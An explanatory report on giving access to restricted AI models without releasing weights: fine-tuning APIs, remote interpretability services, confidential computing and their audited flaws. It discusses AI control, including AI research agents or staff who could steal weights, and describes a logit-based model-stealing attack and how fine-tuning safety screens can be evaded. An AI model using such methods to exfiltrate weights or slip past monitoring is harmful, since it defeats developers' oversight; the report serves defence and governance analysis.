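It is unclear which effect is larger. *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, which the AI safety research group Redwood Research published a week after the launch, lists the round trips and the loss of flexibility as possible sources of inefficiency and shared batches as a possible efficiency gain. Redwood did not know whether the interface was less efficient than running fine-tuning directly.

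### Uses that remain poorly served

Continued pretraining is possible through such a service but expensive. An adapter with under 1% as many weights as the model may be too small to store everything in a large body of new text. After its trouble with LoRA, Thomson Reuters took an open-weight model, continued its pretraining on the company's own data, then put it through several more stages of training. Redwood notes that a Tinker-style interface could easily train all the weights, but the host could then no longer batch different customers' runs together and would need a full copy of the model for each customer. Snowflake's *Cortex Training* announces a service that already offers full-parameter training through low-level calls. Thinking Machines listed full fine-tuning as a planned feature in October 2025 but has since kept Tinker to LoRA.

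A user who has downloaded two adapters trained on the same base model can merge them without the base weights, because B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ is the same as a single adapter with twice the rank. The combined model may still perform worse than the base model with either adapter alone. Merging the base model with another laboratory's model is possible only if one host has both sets of weights and agrees to do it.

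A host can offer part of the benefit of compression. OpenAI suggested that customers save GPT-4.1's best answers and use them to fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini, which is cheaper to run. Tinker's custom losses go further by letting users train a small model on several candidate tokens for each position, each with a target probability taken from a larger model. In OpenAI's case, the smaller model still runs only on OpenAI's servers. Neither method helps someone who needs a compact version of the restricted model on a laptop, unless the developer permits distillation into an open model.

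Users can't try new architectures through these calls, which let them decide what the model learns but not how its layers calculate. A custom loss receives only log-probabilities, so it can't depend on the model's activations. Researchers who design layers or update rules would have to work on smaller open models. That is often acceptable because, as Redwood says of research inside companies, much of this work can use small models or early versions of large ones.

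### Whether anyone offers a closed frontier model this way

By late 2026, the public services that offered low-level calls ran on open-weight models. Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) says the service started with 14 Qwen and Llama models and added more than 20 others, including models from DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, with up to a trillion parameters. Snowflake's service and the one described in Together AI's *Together Post-Training* also use open-weight models, and Together's customers also write their own training loops. These services help users who lack hardware or engineers, but they do not yet show that the design can substitute for access to weights that a developer refuses to release.

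Inkling 2 Small came closest. Thinking Machines announced it on 6 November and planned to publish the weights the following week, but it is not clear whether Tinker customers could fine-tune the model before then. It was not a frontier model in any case.

Closed models were available mainly through the older kind of service, which was shrinking. OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July to those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model. Its remaining customers can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working on 14 January, along with the models they were built on. OpenAI offered reinforcement fine-tuning on only one model, o4-mini, and *Deprecations* listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for that model and its fine-tuned versions. Since CSET judged closed models by OpenAI's service, a repeat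 of its study in 2027 would find a wider gap between closed and open models unless another company's service had replaced OpenAI's.

Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists GPT-5 in a private preview, again with a fixed algorithm and a grader. That version dates from August 2025, and OpenAI is withdrawing it from its own API on 11 December. More flexible offers may exist from Google, Anthropic or Amazon, or under private contracts with large customers.

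Engineering probably isn't what stops closed developers from letting users adapt their models. Thinking Machines says Tinker gives everyone the same kind of API that frontier laboratories use internally. But a developer would have to decide whether to let customers download their adapters. An adapter's matrices have the same outer dimensions as the layers they modify, so a download would reveal the size of those layers, which developers of closed models often keep secret. If the developer forbids downloads, customers lose their adapters when the service closes. Downloaded adapters for a closed model would also lose most of their value then, since an adapter is useless without the base model it was trained on.

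Export restrictions might make the same distinction. Training through an API served from China seems to fall outside China's draft controls, as other uses of such an API do. But a downloaded adapter is a set of trained weights that crosses the border, and it is unclear whether an exporter would need a licence for it.

### Keeping weights from a developer's own researchers

A developer that publishes no weights still has to let its own staff work on the model. Redwood's "informed guess" was that 90% of the researchers at frontier developers who do fine-tuning run their own scripts on machines that can read the weights. These researchers could steal the weights by saving a copy and moving it elsewhere in pieces. They could also retrain the model or run it without leaving a log, and they can see its architecture. Redwood has the same worry about AI agents that do research inside these companies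 with the same permissions.

An internal service like Tinker would remove most of these opportunities, because the researcher would send data and loss functions and get results back. Attackers could still target the servers, but Redwood considers them far easier to defend than weights that hundreds of people can open. It also doubts that researchers would resist. They were glad to stop running models themselves once their companies offered central inference servers, and they had not adopted earlier training services only because those were too rigid.

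Redwood thinks that most machine-learning research at these companies, perhaps the vast majority, could go on without direct access to the weights of powerful models. Research on reinforcement-learning methods, new training tasks and how training affects a model's personality could use the interface as it stands. Pretraining research, performance engineering and new update rules need closer access, but small models or early versions of large ones are usually enough. Research on compression might need the final model. The main exception is the study of a model's internals. Redwood argues that removing direct access for most researchers would be a big gain even if 10% kept it, because security staff could concentrate on them.

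These figures are one group's judgement from October 2025, not a survey. Redwood had early access to Tinker in return for bug reports and the use of its name in the launch announcement. The 90% guess seems to conflict with Thinking Machines' remark about what frontier laboratories use internally. Both could be true if laboratories run such a service for some teams while most researchers keep using their own scripts. Thinking Machines has a commercial reason to compare its product with the laboratories' own tools, but its founder used to run technology at one of them. The guess may therefore have been too high or out of date.

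If laboratories adopted such services, a rule about who may hold weights would disrupt them less, because staff without clearance could continue most of their work. But the June directive to Anthropic restricted access to the models themselves, not only to the weights, so an internal API would probably not have satisfied it.

### Misuse and the host's defences

Harmful fine-tuning can be hard to detect, and Redwood was unsure whether hosts could reliably prevent it. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* accepts that a fine-tuning API allows worse misuse than inference alone, but considers it less risky than releasing the weights because the provider can monitor use, keep safeguards in place and revoke access.

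OpenAI automatically screens the training file before a fine-tuning job starts. When the job ends, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories, such as violence, self-harm and illicit acts, and blocks it if too many answers in a category fail. If a customer pauses a job to use the partly trained model, that version must pass too. OpenAI tells blocked customers which categories failed so that honest customers can correct their data.

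The guide gives no figures for how much harmful training these checks catch, or how many legitimate models they block. The categories fit ordinary content rules better than the dangers that governments cite when they restrict weights. None is specific to cyberattacks or biological weapons, which presumably fall under "illicit". Even if 300 test answers in a category all pass, the true failure rate on similar requests could be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. That rate may be acceptable for insults but not for help with a weapon.

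A host that offers low-level calls may never receive a complete training file to screen, so it has to rely more on testing the resulting model and monitoring its use. If the base model is closed, the host can keep monitoring as long as anyone uses the adapter, because the adapter only works on the host's servers. By contrast, Tinker's customers can download an adapter, combine it with the public base model and run the result elsewhere. Misuse of a closed model behind such a service would therefore be easier to control than misuse of the open models these services now offer.

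The host can also assume that its checks will fail and measure how much harm a misused model could do. Before releasing Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and tested them on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These versions gave no more help than existing open-weight models. The finding is useful because it does not depend on detecting malicious users, but it comes from the developer's own tests, and Thinking Machines says the two models were not among the most capable.

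A model that a government restricts because of its dangerous skills would probably do worse on the same test. Its developer could still offer fine-tuning to vetted customers, and Thinking Machines suggests starting with people who build defences. It cites the winners of a US government cybersecurity competition, who fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Their training data may resemble an attacker's, so a strict automatic screen could block these customers, and a person would have to review their applications. A small clinic or university group without a security office may not pass that review or may not think it worth the trouble. Its residual loss is then all the value that fine-tuning the restricted model would add over the best open one.

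## Letting researchers study the inside of a model they cannot download

A fine-tuning service lets researchers change a model's behavior but not study the internals that produce it. In 27% of CSET's papers, researchers examined a model's internals. Redwood claimed that a developer's staff can work without direct access to weights, and treated this kind of study as the main exception.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposes a way for researchers to study the inside of a model remotely. A file of weights is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use, and publishing the file gives them both. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can let people use the tool in certain ways without giving them the information. Shevlane doubted that publishing only part of the information would achieve the same thing. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a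 chatbot they feared would give offensive replies, by releasing the model without the code that turns its calculations into text. The model was unusable without that code, but users who found a replacement online had full use of it.

Under structured access, a developer controls who may use a model and for what, and stops users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape those controls. Shevlane suggested two arrangements for interpretability research. A researcher could upload an analysis tool, and the developer would run it on the model and send back the results. Or the developer could give approved researchers deeper access if they promised not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. Shevlane left open how deep an analysis could go before it revealed too much about the model.

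### Levels of access

For each token, or word fragment, that a language model processes, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The model then gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into the final probabilities. A provider can expose any of these numbers without releasing the weights.

| Level | What the researcher can do | Research it supports |
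|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Read the model's text | Tests of behaviour; attempts to get past safeguards by prompting |
| Token probabilities | See how likely the model thought each next token | Measuring confidence; comparing versions of a model |
| Activations, read only | Copy or analyse the numbers in chosen layers | Detecting false answers or hostile instructions from internal signals |
| Activations, changed | Edit those numbers and watch the output | Testing what causes a behaviour; checking how easily refusals fail |
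| Gradients | See how a small change to any input or activation would affect a result | Tracing an answer to its causes; searching for inputs that break the model |
| Full weights | Anything | Permanent edits, compression, unrestricted retraining by a simulated attacker |

A researcher who can read a model's activations can train a probe, a small classifier that takes a layer's activations and predicts, say, whether the model's answer is false. A successful probe shows that the layer contains the information but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, the researcher has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

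In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) surveyed 20 published methods that work on a model's internals during inference and picked ten to represent them. A service that allowed only reading would support three of the ten. The other seven write new values into the computation, three of them only under some condition. For example, one reads layer 12, compares the activations with a stored pattern, and pushes layers 15 to 23 towards refusal if the match is close enough. The survey covers methods someone might run on a live model, so it leaves out much laboratory work.

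Gradients matter most for robustness research. The security team in CSET's sample needed them to make images that control a model's output, and an attacker would want them for the same reason. A developer might reasonably give activations to many academics and gradients to a few auditors. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) recommends matching each style of access to a group in this way, such as government institutes, auditors or the public. It also warns that the styles are not always distinct, because a user may be able to work out one part of a model from access to another.

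### How a remote service runs an experiment

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service built at Northeastern University, already offers most of these levels for open-weight models. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, it works with a publicly funded supercomputing centre in Illinois, and access is free. Researchers write their experiments with a companion programming library called NNsight. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, explain how the two work together:

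1. The library downloads an empty version of the model to the researcher's computer. It contains the shape of every layer but no weights.
2. The researcher writes ordinary Python code that refers to the model's layers. The library doesn't run this code. It records each operation in a graph, along with the points where the experiment takes a value out of the model or puts one back.
3. The library sends the graph to NDIF as a text file.
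4. NDIF passes the graph to a copy of the model that is already in memory. A very large model is spread over many GPUs, and each group of GPUs receives the whole graph.
5. The model starts computing. When it reaches a layer that the graph mentions, the server carries out the researcher's operations and then lets the model continue.
6. The server returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

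A standard experiment called activation patching needs only a few lines. The researcher gives the model two sentences, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and the same sentence about the Louvre, and copies one activation from the first into the second:

```
layer = model.model.layers[5]
with model.trace([colosseum, louvre], remote=True):
    layer.output[0][1, 6, :] = layer.output[0][0, 5, :]
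    answer = model.output.save()
```

The third line copies layer 5's activations at the last token of "Colosseum" over those at the last token of "Louvre". The model then completes the sentence about the Louvre with "Rome" instead of "Paris". So at layer 5, that position carries the information the model uses to name the city. The library rejects any experiment that uses a later value to change an earlier point in the same run, since the model has already passed that point.

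Researchers can use the same method to work with gradients and to train a LoRA adapter on the server. Because the experiment is a file, a second team can rerun it on the same hosted model without rebuilding the first team's setup.

Such a service is more useful than the weights to many laboratories, because they could not afford the GPUs to run a very large model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 papers on the internals of open models and found that 60.6% of those published after February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on a common test of general knowledge, although much stronger open models were available. In 2024 the median newly released open model was about ten times the size of the median model that researchers studied. A laboratory that cannot afford those GPUs loses little when a developer withholds the weights of a very large model, as long as someone offers remote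 access to the model.

### What editing a computation costs in speed

Sending an experiment over a network adds a delay, but loading a large model takes much longer. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured 43.6 seconds to load the model on their own GPUs and 2.0 seconds to run a patching experiment. Through NDIF, setup took 0.7 seconds and the experiment took 2.4, so the first result arrived after about 3 seconds instead of 46. Each later experiment ran about 0.4 seconds slower than on local machines, so a researcher with enough GPUs to run the model locally would save time overall after roughly 114 runs.

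Petals, an earlier system that shares a model among volunteers' computers, sends the activations to the researcher's machine for editing and waits for the edited version before continuing. This takes far longer than editing on the server, and every exchange gives the user raw activations.

Editing on the server still slows the model down. Commercial hosts run models on engines such as vLLM, which record the sequence of GPU instructions once and replay it without further help from the CPU. If a researcher inserts code between two layers, the recording can't be replayed and the CPU has to launch every instruction separately. Blum and colleagues found that changing one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model increased the delay between tokens by 154% with NNsight and by 443% with TransformerLens, another popular research library.

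Their own system, OrigaMI, builds the edit into the recorded sequence before the engine starts, which increased the delay by only 1.2%. Other engineers have reached similar designs. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in that does this by default and reports a small slowdown. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that reads and steers models with up to 70 billion parameters at normal speed. These are the developers' claims about their own software, but they agree that the large slowdowns come from how the older libraries work, not from editing activations itself.

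Some internal values take more time and memory to expose than others. Attention scores, which measure how much each token draws on each earlier one, are slow to expose because fast inference engines never store them. They can also take up a lot of memory, since each part of a layer that computes them produces up to N² scores for a text of N tokens. OrigaMI keeps only the scores above a threshold τ. Within each part, the scores for one token add up to 1, so at most 1/τ of them can exceed the threshold. With τ = 0.05, that limits storage to 20 scores per token in each part, however long the text is. This added 4.9% to the delay between tokens, compared with 22.7% for recalculating the scores. Sparse autoencoders, which translate activations into a much longer list of more interpretable features, also need a lot of memory. Running them on five layers added between 13.5% and 42.8% to the delay,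 depending on the model.

Batching is the other difficulty, since an edit meant for one request must not affect the others in the same batch. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, NDIF ran each request in its own pass, so the median wait grew roughly in proportion to the number of users as that number rose from 1 to 100. They planned to combine requests later. OrigaMI already combines them, using a table with one bit for each pair of request and edit to record whether the edit applies to that request.

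OrigaMI suits methods that many people use repeatedly, because its compiler must build in each method before the engine starts. It doesn't strictly separate one method's memory from another's or check custom code for safety, and Blum and colleagues say a production system would need to do both. A host that accepts experiments from strangers would want to run a short list of approved operations on the fast engine and everything else on a slower, isolated machine.

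### What the numbers reveal about the model

Probabilities and activations are useful to researchers because they contain information about the model, and some of that information is about the weights. The simplest case is the last step of the computation. The model multiplies its final list of activations h, which has d entries, by a matrix W to get the logits:

z = Wh.

A model may have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension d of 8,192. Its logit vector z then has 100,000 entries but can vary in only 8,192 independent directions. If d were 2, every possible z would lie on a single plane, however large the vocabulary. Someone who collects enough complete logit vectors can count the independent directions and so learn d, which is a good clue to the size of the whole model.

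Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that a model's final matrix could be recovered even from commercial services that never returned complete logit vectors. They used two ordinary features, the probabilities of the most likely tokens and a setting that let customers raise or lower the score of chosen tokens. For under $20 they recovered the whole final matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, apart from a transformation that the outputs can't determine, and confirmed hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering its full matrix would cost under $2,000. OpenAI approved the extraction in advance and confirmed that it had worked, and the team then deleted the data.

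OpenAI and Google later changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Limits on these features also affect researchers who used them to measure a model's confidence.

The attack did not recover the rest of the model's weights. With the sizes above, the final matrix has about 819 million entries, less than 0.1% of the weights in a trillion-weight model. Carlini and colleagues thought extensions of the attack might recover more.

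A service that returns raw activations reveals the model's hidden dimension in its first reply, because the hidden dimension is the length of the list. NDIF reveals even more about a model's design, since users start by downloading the shape of every layer. It also lets users work with a copy of the model's parameters, so that they can't damage the original that others are using. This is harmless for a public model, but it would expose the weights of a secret one. The version of NNsight announced in June 2025 (NDIF, 2025) lets users run any code inside an experiment, which is convenient but gives the host much more to check. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies with secret models could technically adopt their system. Those companies would have to close these gaps first. They should also avoid returning the raw values on both sides of the same matrix, because ordinary algebra can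 then recover the matrix.

### How much a thief would have to read

Suppose a service lets users read one layer of a model with a hidden dimension of 8,192, and stores each value in two bytes. Every token then yields

8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes,

or about 16 kilobytes. Suppose also that the weights take up one terabyte (10¹² bytes) and that no one can compress them. A user can't learn a terabyte of unpredictable information from less than a terabyte of replies, however clever the questions, so an exact copy requires at least

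10¹² / 16,384 ≈ 61 million tokens.

This is a minimum, and no known attack on a whole model comes close to it. Text alone leaks information far more slowly. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so a thief would need at least roughly 480 billion tokens. If the thief can read all the layers of an 80-layer model, the minimum is about 760,000 tokens, and accepting weights at half the precision halves that number.

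Price won't stop anyone at this scale, because 61 million tokens cost about $305 at $5 per million, the price Solaiman and colleagues list for input to Llama 3.1 405B. Limiting the data that leaves the server works better. At 100 megabytes a day, one account would need 27 years to receive a terabyte. A hundred accounts working together would need only 100 days, so the host also has to know who its users are.

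Honest research can need as much data as theft. Training a probe on a million tokens takes 16 gigabytes of activations, which is far below the floor but would use up 164 days of that allowance. A large sparse autoencoder may need 500 million tokens, or about 8 terabytes, which is eight times the size of the model. Researchers can avoid the problem by training on the host's machines and downloading only the results. Shevlane's first arrangement, in which the developer runs the researcher's tool, therefore protects weights much better than a service that lets people download activations.

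The counting argument covers only exact copies. Carlini and colleagues distinguish between a stolen model that behaves like the original on every input and one that only performs as well on some type of task. A commercial rival usually needs only the second, and can get it by distillation. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each amount to about 2 gigabytes of text, 0.2% of the terabyte, and may contain most of what the rival wants. Activations probably make imitation more efficient, since the rival can train its model to match thousands of internal numbers per token as well as the token itself. A limit on data can therefore protect the weights without protecting the model's abilities. To guard against imitation, the host has to rely on knowing its users and watching for unusual patterns of requests.

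### Access for outside auditors

An auditor judging whether a restricted model is safe may need gradients, edits that aren't on any approved list, and a version of the model without its usual safeguards. A developer wouldn't offer this access to the public, but could offer it to a few people under stricter conditions.

Vetting, Shevlane's second arrangement, is the easiest condition to impose. The developer checks who the auditors are and what they plan to do, and has them sign an agreement. This deters auditors who have a reputation to lose, but it doesn't physically limit what any of them can copy.

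Auditors can study a model's internals in a secure room at the developer's site. They work on a machine with no outside connection, and the developer's staff inspect whatever they take out. Even a long report is about a megabyte, a millionth the size of a terabyte of weights, so an auditor who can take out only a report cannot take the weights. But the auditors have to travel, and the developer sees every result before anyone else does and learns which weaknesses they looked for.

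A trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a processor, could in principle hide the weights from the auditor and the auditor's tests from the developer. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a summary by the policy institute interface of work by more than 30 specialists, describes the use of hardware for private access to models, or for certifying audit results, as "largely unproven."

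NDIF provides the clearest practical evidence from 2025 and 2026 that many researchers can run their own experiments on one shared model. In autumn 2025 NDIF (2025) invited applications for a pilot that loaded further models on request. NDIF uses the permissions that developers set on Hugging Face to check that they have authorised each user of a model. But those users already have access to the weights, which makes the problem easier, so NDIF's record doesn't show whether its design would stop someone from stealing weights.

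Evidence from closed models comes from the developers themselves. Blum and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports on white-box studies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, both carried out before release. They also report that Google uses probes to detect misuse of Gemini and that Anthropic has tested probes on live traffic. The methods evidently work on closed frontier models, and at least two companies have the software to run them. Letting an approved outsider submit a probe would take fairly little additional engineering. The outsider's findings might still not be independent, since the company would choose the auditor, the version of the model and the tools.

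Kembery and colleagues found in 2024 that, with a few exceptions, there was little empirical evidence about the risks and benefits of different styles of access. They asked developers to publish their criteria for granting and withdrawing access, so that outsiders could see why a company had refused an application. Shevlane suggested that governments could require developers to give external researchers a minimum level of access for interpretability tests, or that an independent body could host models from many developers and decide who may do what with them. A government that restricts a model's weights could include the access requirement in the same rule, so that auditors who can no longer download the model have a right to inspect it.

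## Keeping users' data private when the provider runs the model

A fine-tuning service or a remote research service has to receive the user's text to process it, which may be enough to rule the service out for a hospital or a bank. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own server doesn't send patient records to anyone, and outsiders don't learn that it asked a question. Its staff can still leak the records, but an attacker who breaks into the hospital gets only that hospital's data, whereas a breach of a large provider could expose data from many customers at once.

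Ordinary encryption protects text only on its way to the provider. The provider's GPUs need readable text to calculate an answer, so the service has to decrypt it somewhere. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the company's private AI service in 2024, explains that customers of most cloud AI services can't confirm that the provider keeps a promise not to log requests or that the server runs the software the provider claims. They also can't limit the emergency access that administrators use during an outage, when someone may copy user data by accident or on purpose. To match the privacy of running a model locally, a hosted service has to prove to customers that it doesn't log their requests, that it runs the software it claims to run, and that administrators can't use emergency access to copy their data.

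The main tool for keeping this data private is a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that only it can access, which is meant to stop the operating system, the administrators and the machine's owner from reading the memory. The hardware can also produce a signed report, called an attestation, that lets a remote device check which software is running in the enclave.

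### One request to Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses Private Cloud Compute for requests that are too demanding for the model on an iPhone. In the original version, which runs on Apple's own chips, the whole server acts as the enclave. Apple calls each server a node. A request goes through these steps:

1. The node starts up. Its security chip lets it load only programs that Apple has signed and approved for that particular node, and nobody can add programs while it runs.
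2. The node measures its software by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single byte. It reports the fingerprint in a signed attestation, along with a public key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only this node can open.
3. The phone asks for a node. An outside company relays the request and so hides the phone's internet address from Apple. A single-use credential shows that the sender may use the service without showing who the sender is. Apple's load balancer, which spreads work across the servers, replies with a small set of available nodes.
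4. The phone checks each node's certificate and compares its fingerprint with a public log of the software that Apple has released for the service. If nothing in the log matches, the phone sends that node nothing.
5. The phone encrypts the prompt with a fresh key K, then encrypts K separately for each approved node.
6. One of those nodes recovers K, decrypts the prompt, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer.
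7. The node deletes the request. It has no general logging system and no remote login for staff. It also discards its storage keys at every restart, so anything that a program wrote to disk by mistake becomes unreadable.

The load balancer handles the encrypted prompt and the encrypted copies of K, but it holds none of the private keys needed to decrypt them.

Apple assumes that a sophisticated attacker might physically take over a node, and it limits what that attacker would gain. The routing information doesn't identify the user, so the load balancer can't steer a chosen person's requests to the compromised node. If there are 10,000 nodes, each phone encrypts its request for 50 of them, and the balancer chooses nodes evenly, one compromised node can open at most 50/10,000 = 0.5% of requests. If a user sends 100 requests, the chance that the node could have opened at least one is still 1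 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

### What the signed report has to contain

The software's fingerprint is not enough by itself. Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features in WhatsApp, uses enclaves on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, and Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company updated in October 2026, sets out the other parts of the report. In simplified form the report is

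R = Sign(k; M, H(PK), N),

where k is a secret key specific to one processor, M is the fingerprint of the software, H(PK) is the hash of the enclave's public key, and N is a random number that the phone has just sent.

Each part of the report prevents a different attack. If the report omitted H(PK), an impostor could forward a genuine enclave's report, attach its own key and read whatever the phone sent next. If it omitted N, the impostor could replay an old report from software that Meta had since withdrawn. The phone also checks that k belongs to a real processor by following a chain of certificates up to AMD's root key, which is built into the app.

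Attestation can show that the intended software is running, but *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that the software may still contain flaws or a backdoor. A provider could write a program that copies every prompt, and its fingerprint would still be accurate. Apple could not run such a program without leaving a record of it, because the phone accepts only software listed in a public log, and Apple cannot remove an entry without detection. Apple promises to publish each version within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if it has already released the relevant updates, so a bad version could still run for up to three months before outsiders could examine it.

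### What outsiders can check

Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. The three companies make much the same promises, but outsiders can check some companies' promises more thoroughly than others'.

| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Meta Private Processing | Google Private AI Compute, at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the software | Public append-only log | Append-only log kept by Cloudflare | Ledger of fingerprints published by Google |
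| Who can inspect the programs | Anyone | Researchers who meet Meta's conditions | Outside auditors |
| What the user's device checks | That the node's software is in the log | That the software is in the log and the processor is authorised | That the server holds a key, which Google issues after an internal check |
| What stays private | Most of the source code | Models and system prompts | The attestation evidence |

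Apple gives researchers the most to inspect. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists source code Apple has released, including the code that creates and checks attestations and the filter that decides which logs may leave a node. Researchers can also run the node software on a Mac and attack it. Apple also commissioned an independent audit of how it prepares nodes for service.

Users rely on Cloudflare to keep Meta's log honestly, because the log doesn't let anyone verify mathematically that no entry has disappeared. Google's users relied more on the provider itself, since Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release (*Private AI Compute in the cloud*, 2025). Google's service is still the most direct evidence that this approach can work for a restricted model, because it runs the latest Gemini models, whose weights Google doesn't publish.

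In June 2026 Apple extended its system to Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a version that runs on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors, in which Apple still decides which software its phones will trust. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, write that Apple and Google also built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders could inspect that layer. A developer could use this arrangement to offer a restricted model through an approved host without letting the host read customers' prompts. But Apple was still phasing in all the protections over the summer, and InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the updated security guide would come later in the year.

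### Flaws that auditors and attackers found

Outside inspection has found serious problems. The security firm Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks reviewing Meta's system before launch, and its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Another firm, NCC Group (2025), reviewed the part that summarises messages. The table compares some of the findings, as reported by Trail of Bits, heise online's *Writing Help* and Christakis and Swire's *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), with Meta's design of October 2026.

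| Weakness | Meta's later design |
|---|---|
| An old attestation report could pass as a new one | The report must include the phone's random number |
| An attacker could use a processor broken elsewhere to pose as Meta's | A log lists the authorised processors |
| The service didn't check its GPUs | The enclave checks each GPU's signed report and shuts down if it doesn't match |
| The host machine could give the enclave false hardware information at start-up | The start-up program checks that information |
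| Spare network connections gave data a way out | The enclave has no network interface, only a few controlled channels |

Christakis and Swire say that Meta fixed all eight serious flaws before launch, while heise online says that Meta fixed most of the critical ones. Either way, a user who relied on Meta's description of the early design would have had much weaker protection than promised.

Several of these flaws involved information that the fingerprint didn't cover. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that an enclave should never trust such information, because genuine software can misbehave if someone else controls its settings. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a related flaw in the program that prepares one of Apple's nodes as it starts. The flaw let an attacker write files with full administrator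 rights and redirect the node's operating data to an outside server. Comparing the software with the log would not have exposed it, because the flaw was in the software Apple had published. A researcher found it with Apple's public tools and received $150,000.

Google's auditors found milder problems. The Hacker News (2025) reports that NCC Group found a timing pattern in the relay that could identify users under certain conditions. Google considered the risk low because many people use the relay at once. In its reply to NCC Group (2025), Google also said it was fixing two flaws that could let someone overload the service.

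Physical attacks are harder to fix with an update. Christakis and Swire cite TEE.fail, in which researchers broke enclaves by tapping the connection between a processor and its memory. Meta notes that AMD's enclaves aren't designed to stop some side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing. NVIDIA's H100 GPU, which Meta uses, doesn't encrypt its own memory or the links between GPUs. Meta considers those links hard to tap because they are fast, and it is looking at NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs, which can encrypt the links.

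For Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud, Apple keeps a permanent ledger of every machine. Where a compromised component could expose user data, Apple requires attestation to use hardware from at least two independent makers, so an attacker who compromised one maker's chip would still need to compromise another's.

These measures help least when the user distrusts whoever physically controls the machine. The US government feared that the Chinese authorities could obtain what federal employees typed into DeepSeek. An enclave in a Chinese data centre would make that harder, but officials would have to trust that even someone with a state's resources could not tamper with the hardware. An American hospital using an American host faces a threat that is easier to defend against.

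### What the protection costs in speed

An enclave slows a model down mainly when data moves between chips. The H100 GPU computes on unencrypted data in its own memory, so the model's arithmetic needs no extra encryption. But the GPU and the enclave on the main processor have to encrypt everything they send each other and decrypt it on arrival, which takes time.

Each generated word fragment takes up only a few bytes, so encryption adds a roughly fixed delay per fragment. If the delay is 1 millisecond, a small model that needs 10 milliseconds per fragment slows down by 10%, and a large one that needs 50 slows down by 2%. Loading the model slows down far more, because all the weights have to cross the encrypted channel between the main processor and the GPU. At 50 gigabytes per second, 70 gigabytes of weights would load in 1.4 seconds, and at 5 gigabytes per second they would take 14. Very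 large models run on many GPUs that constantly exchange activations, so encrypting the links between GPUs could slow them more than encrypting the channel to the main processor does.

A slowdown measured with one small model on one GPU is weak evidence of the slowdown for a trillion-parameter model on dozens of GPUs. Someone choosing a service should ask for a test with the model and GPUs the service will use, the expected request length, and the expected number of simultaneous users.

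Privacy rules can cost more than encryption. Language models normally store intermediate results for text they have already read, so that they don't have to process a conversation again at every turn. Meta's service keeps these results only for the length of one request, and the phone resends the whole conversation each time. If each of ten exchanges adds 500 tokens, the model has to read

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 27,500

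tokens, compared with 5,000 if it kept the stored results between requests. That is 5.5 times as much reading, although reading a token takes less computing than generating one. A hospital that runs the model locally can keep the stored results for as long as it likes.

### Calculating on encrypted data

Cryptography could remove the need to trust the hardware. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The Paillier scheme, an older method that can only add hidden numbers together, shows how. With a key far too small for real use, one encryption of 2 is 158 and one encryption of 3 is 154. The server multiplies the two, divides by 225 and keeps the remainder:

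158 × 154 = 24,332, which leaves 32.

The user decrypts 32 and gets 5, the sum of 2 and 3. The provider has added the numbers without learning any of them. To multiply a hidden number by a known weight w, it raises the encrypted number to the power w. These two operations are enough to calculate Wx + b, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in a model's layer.

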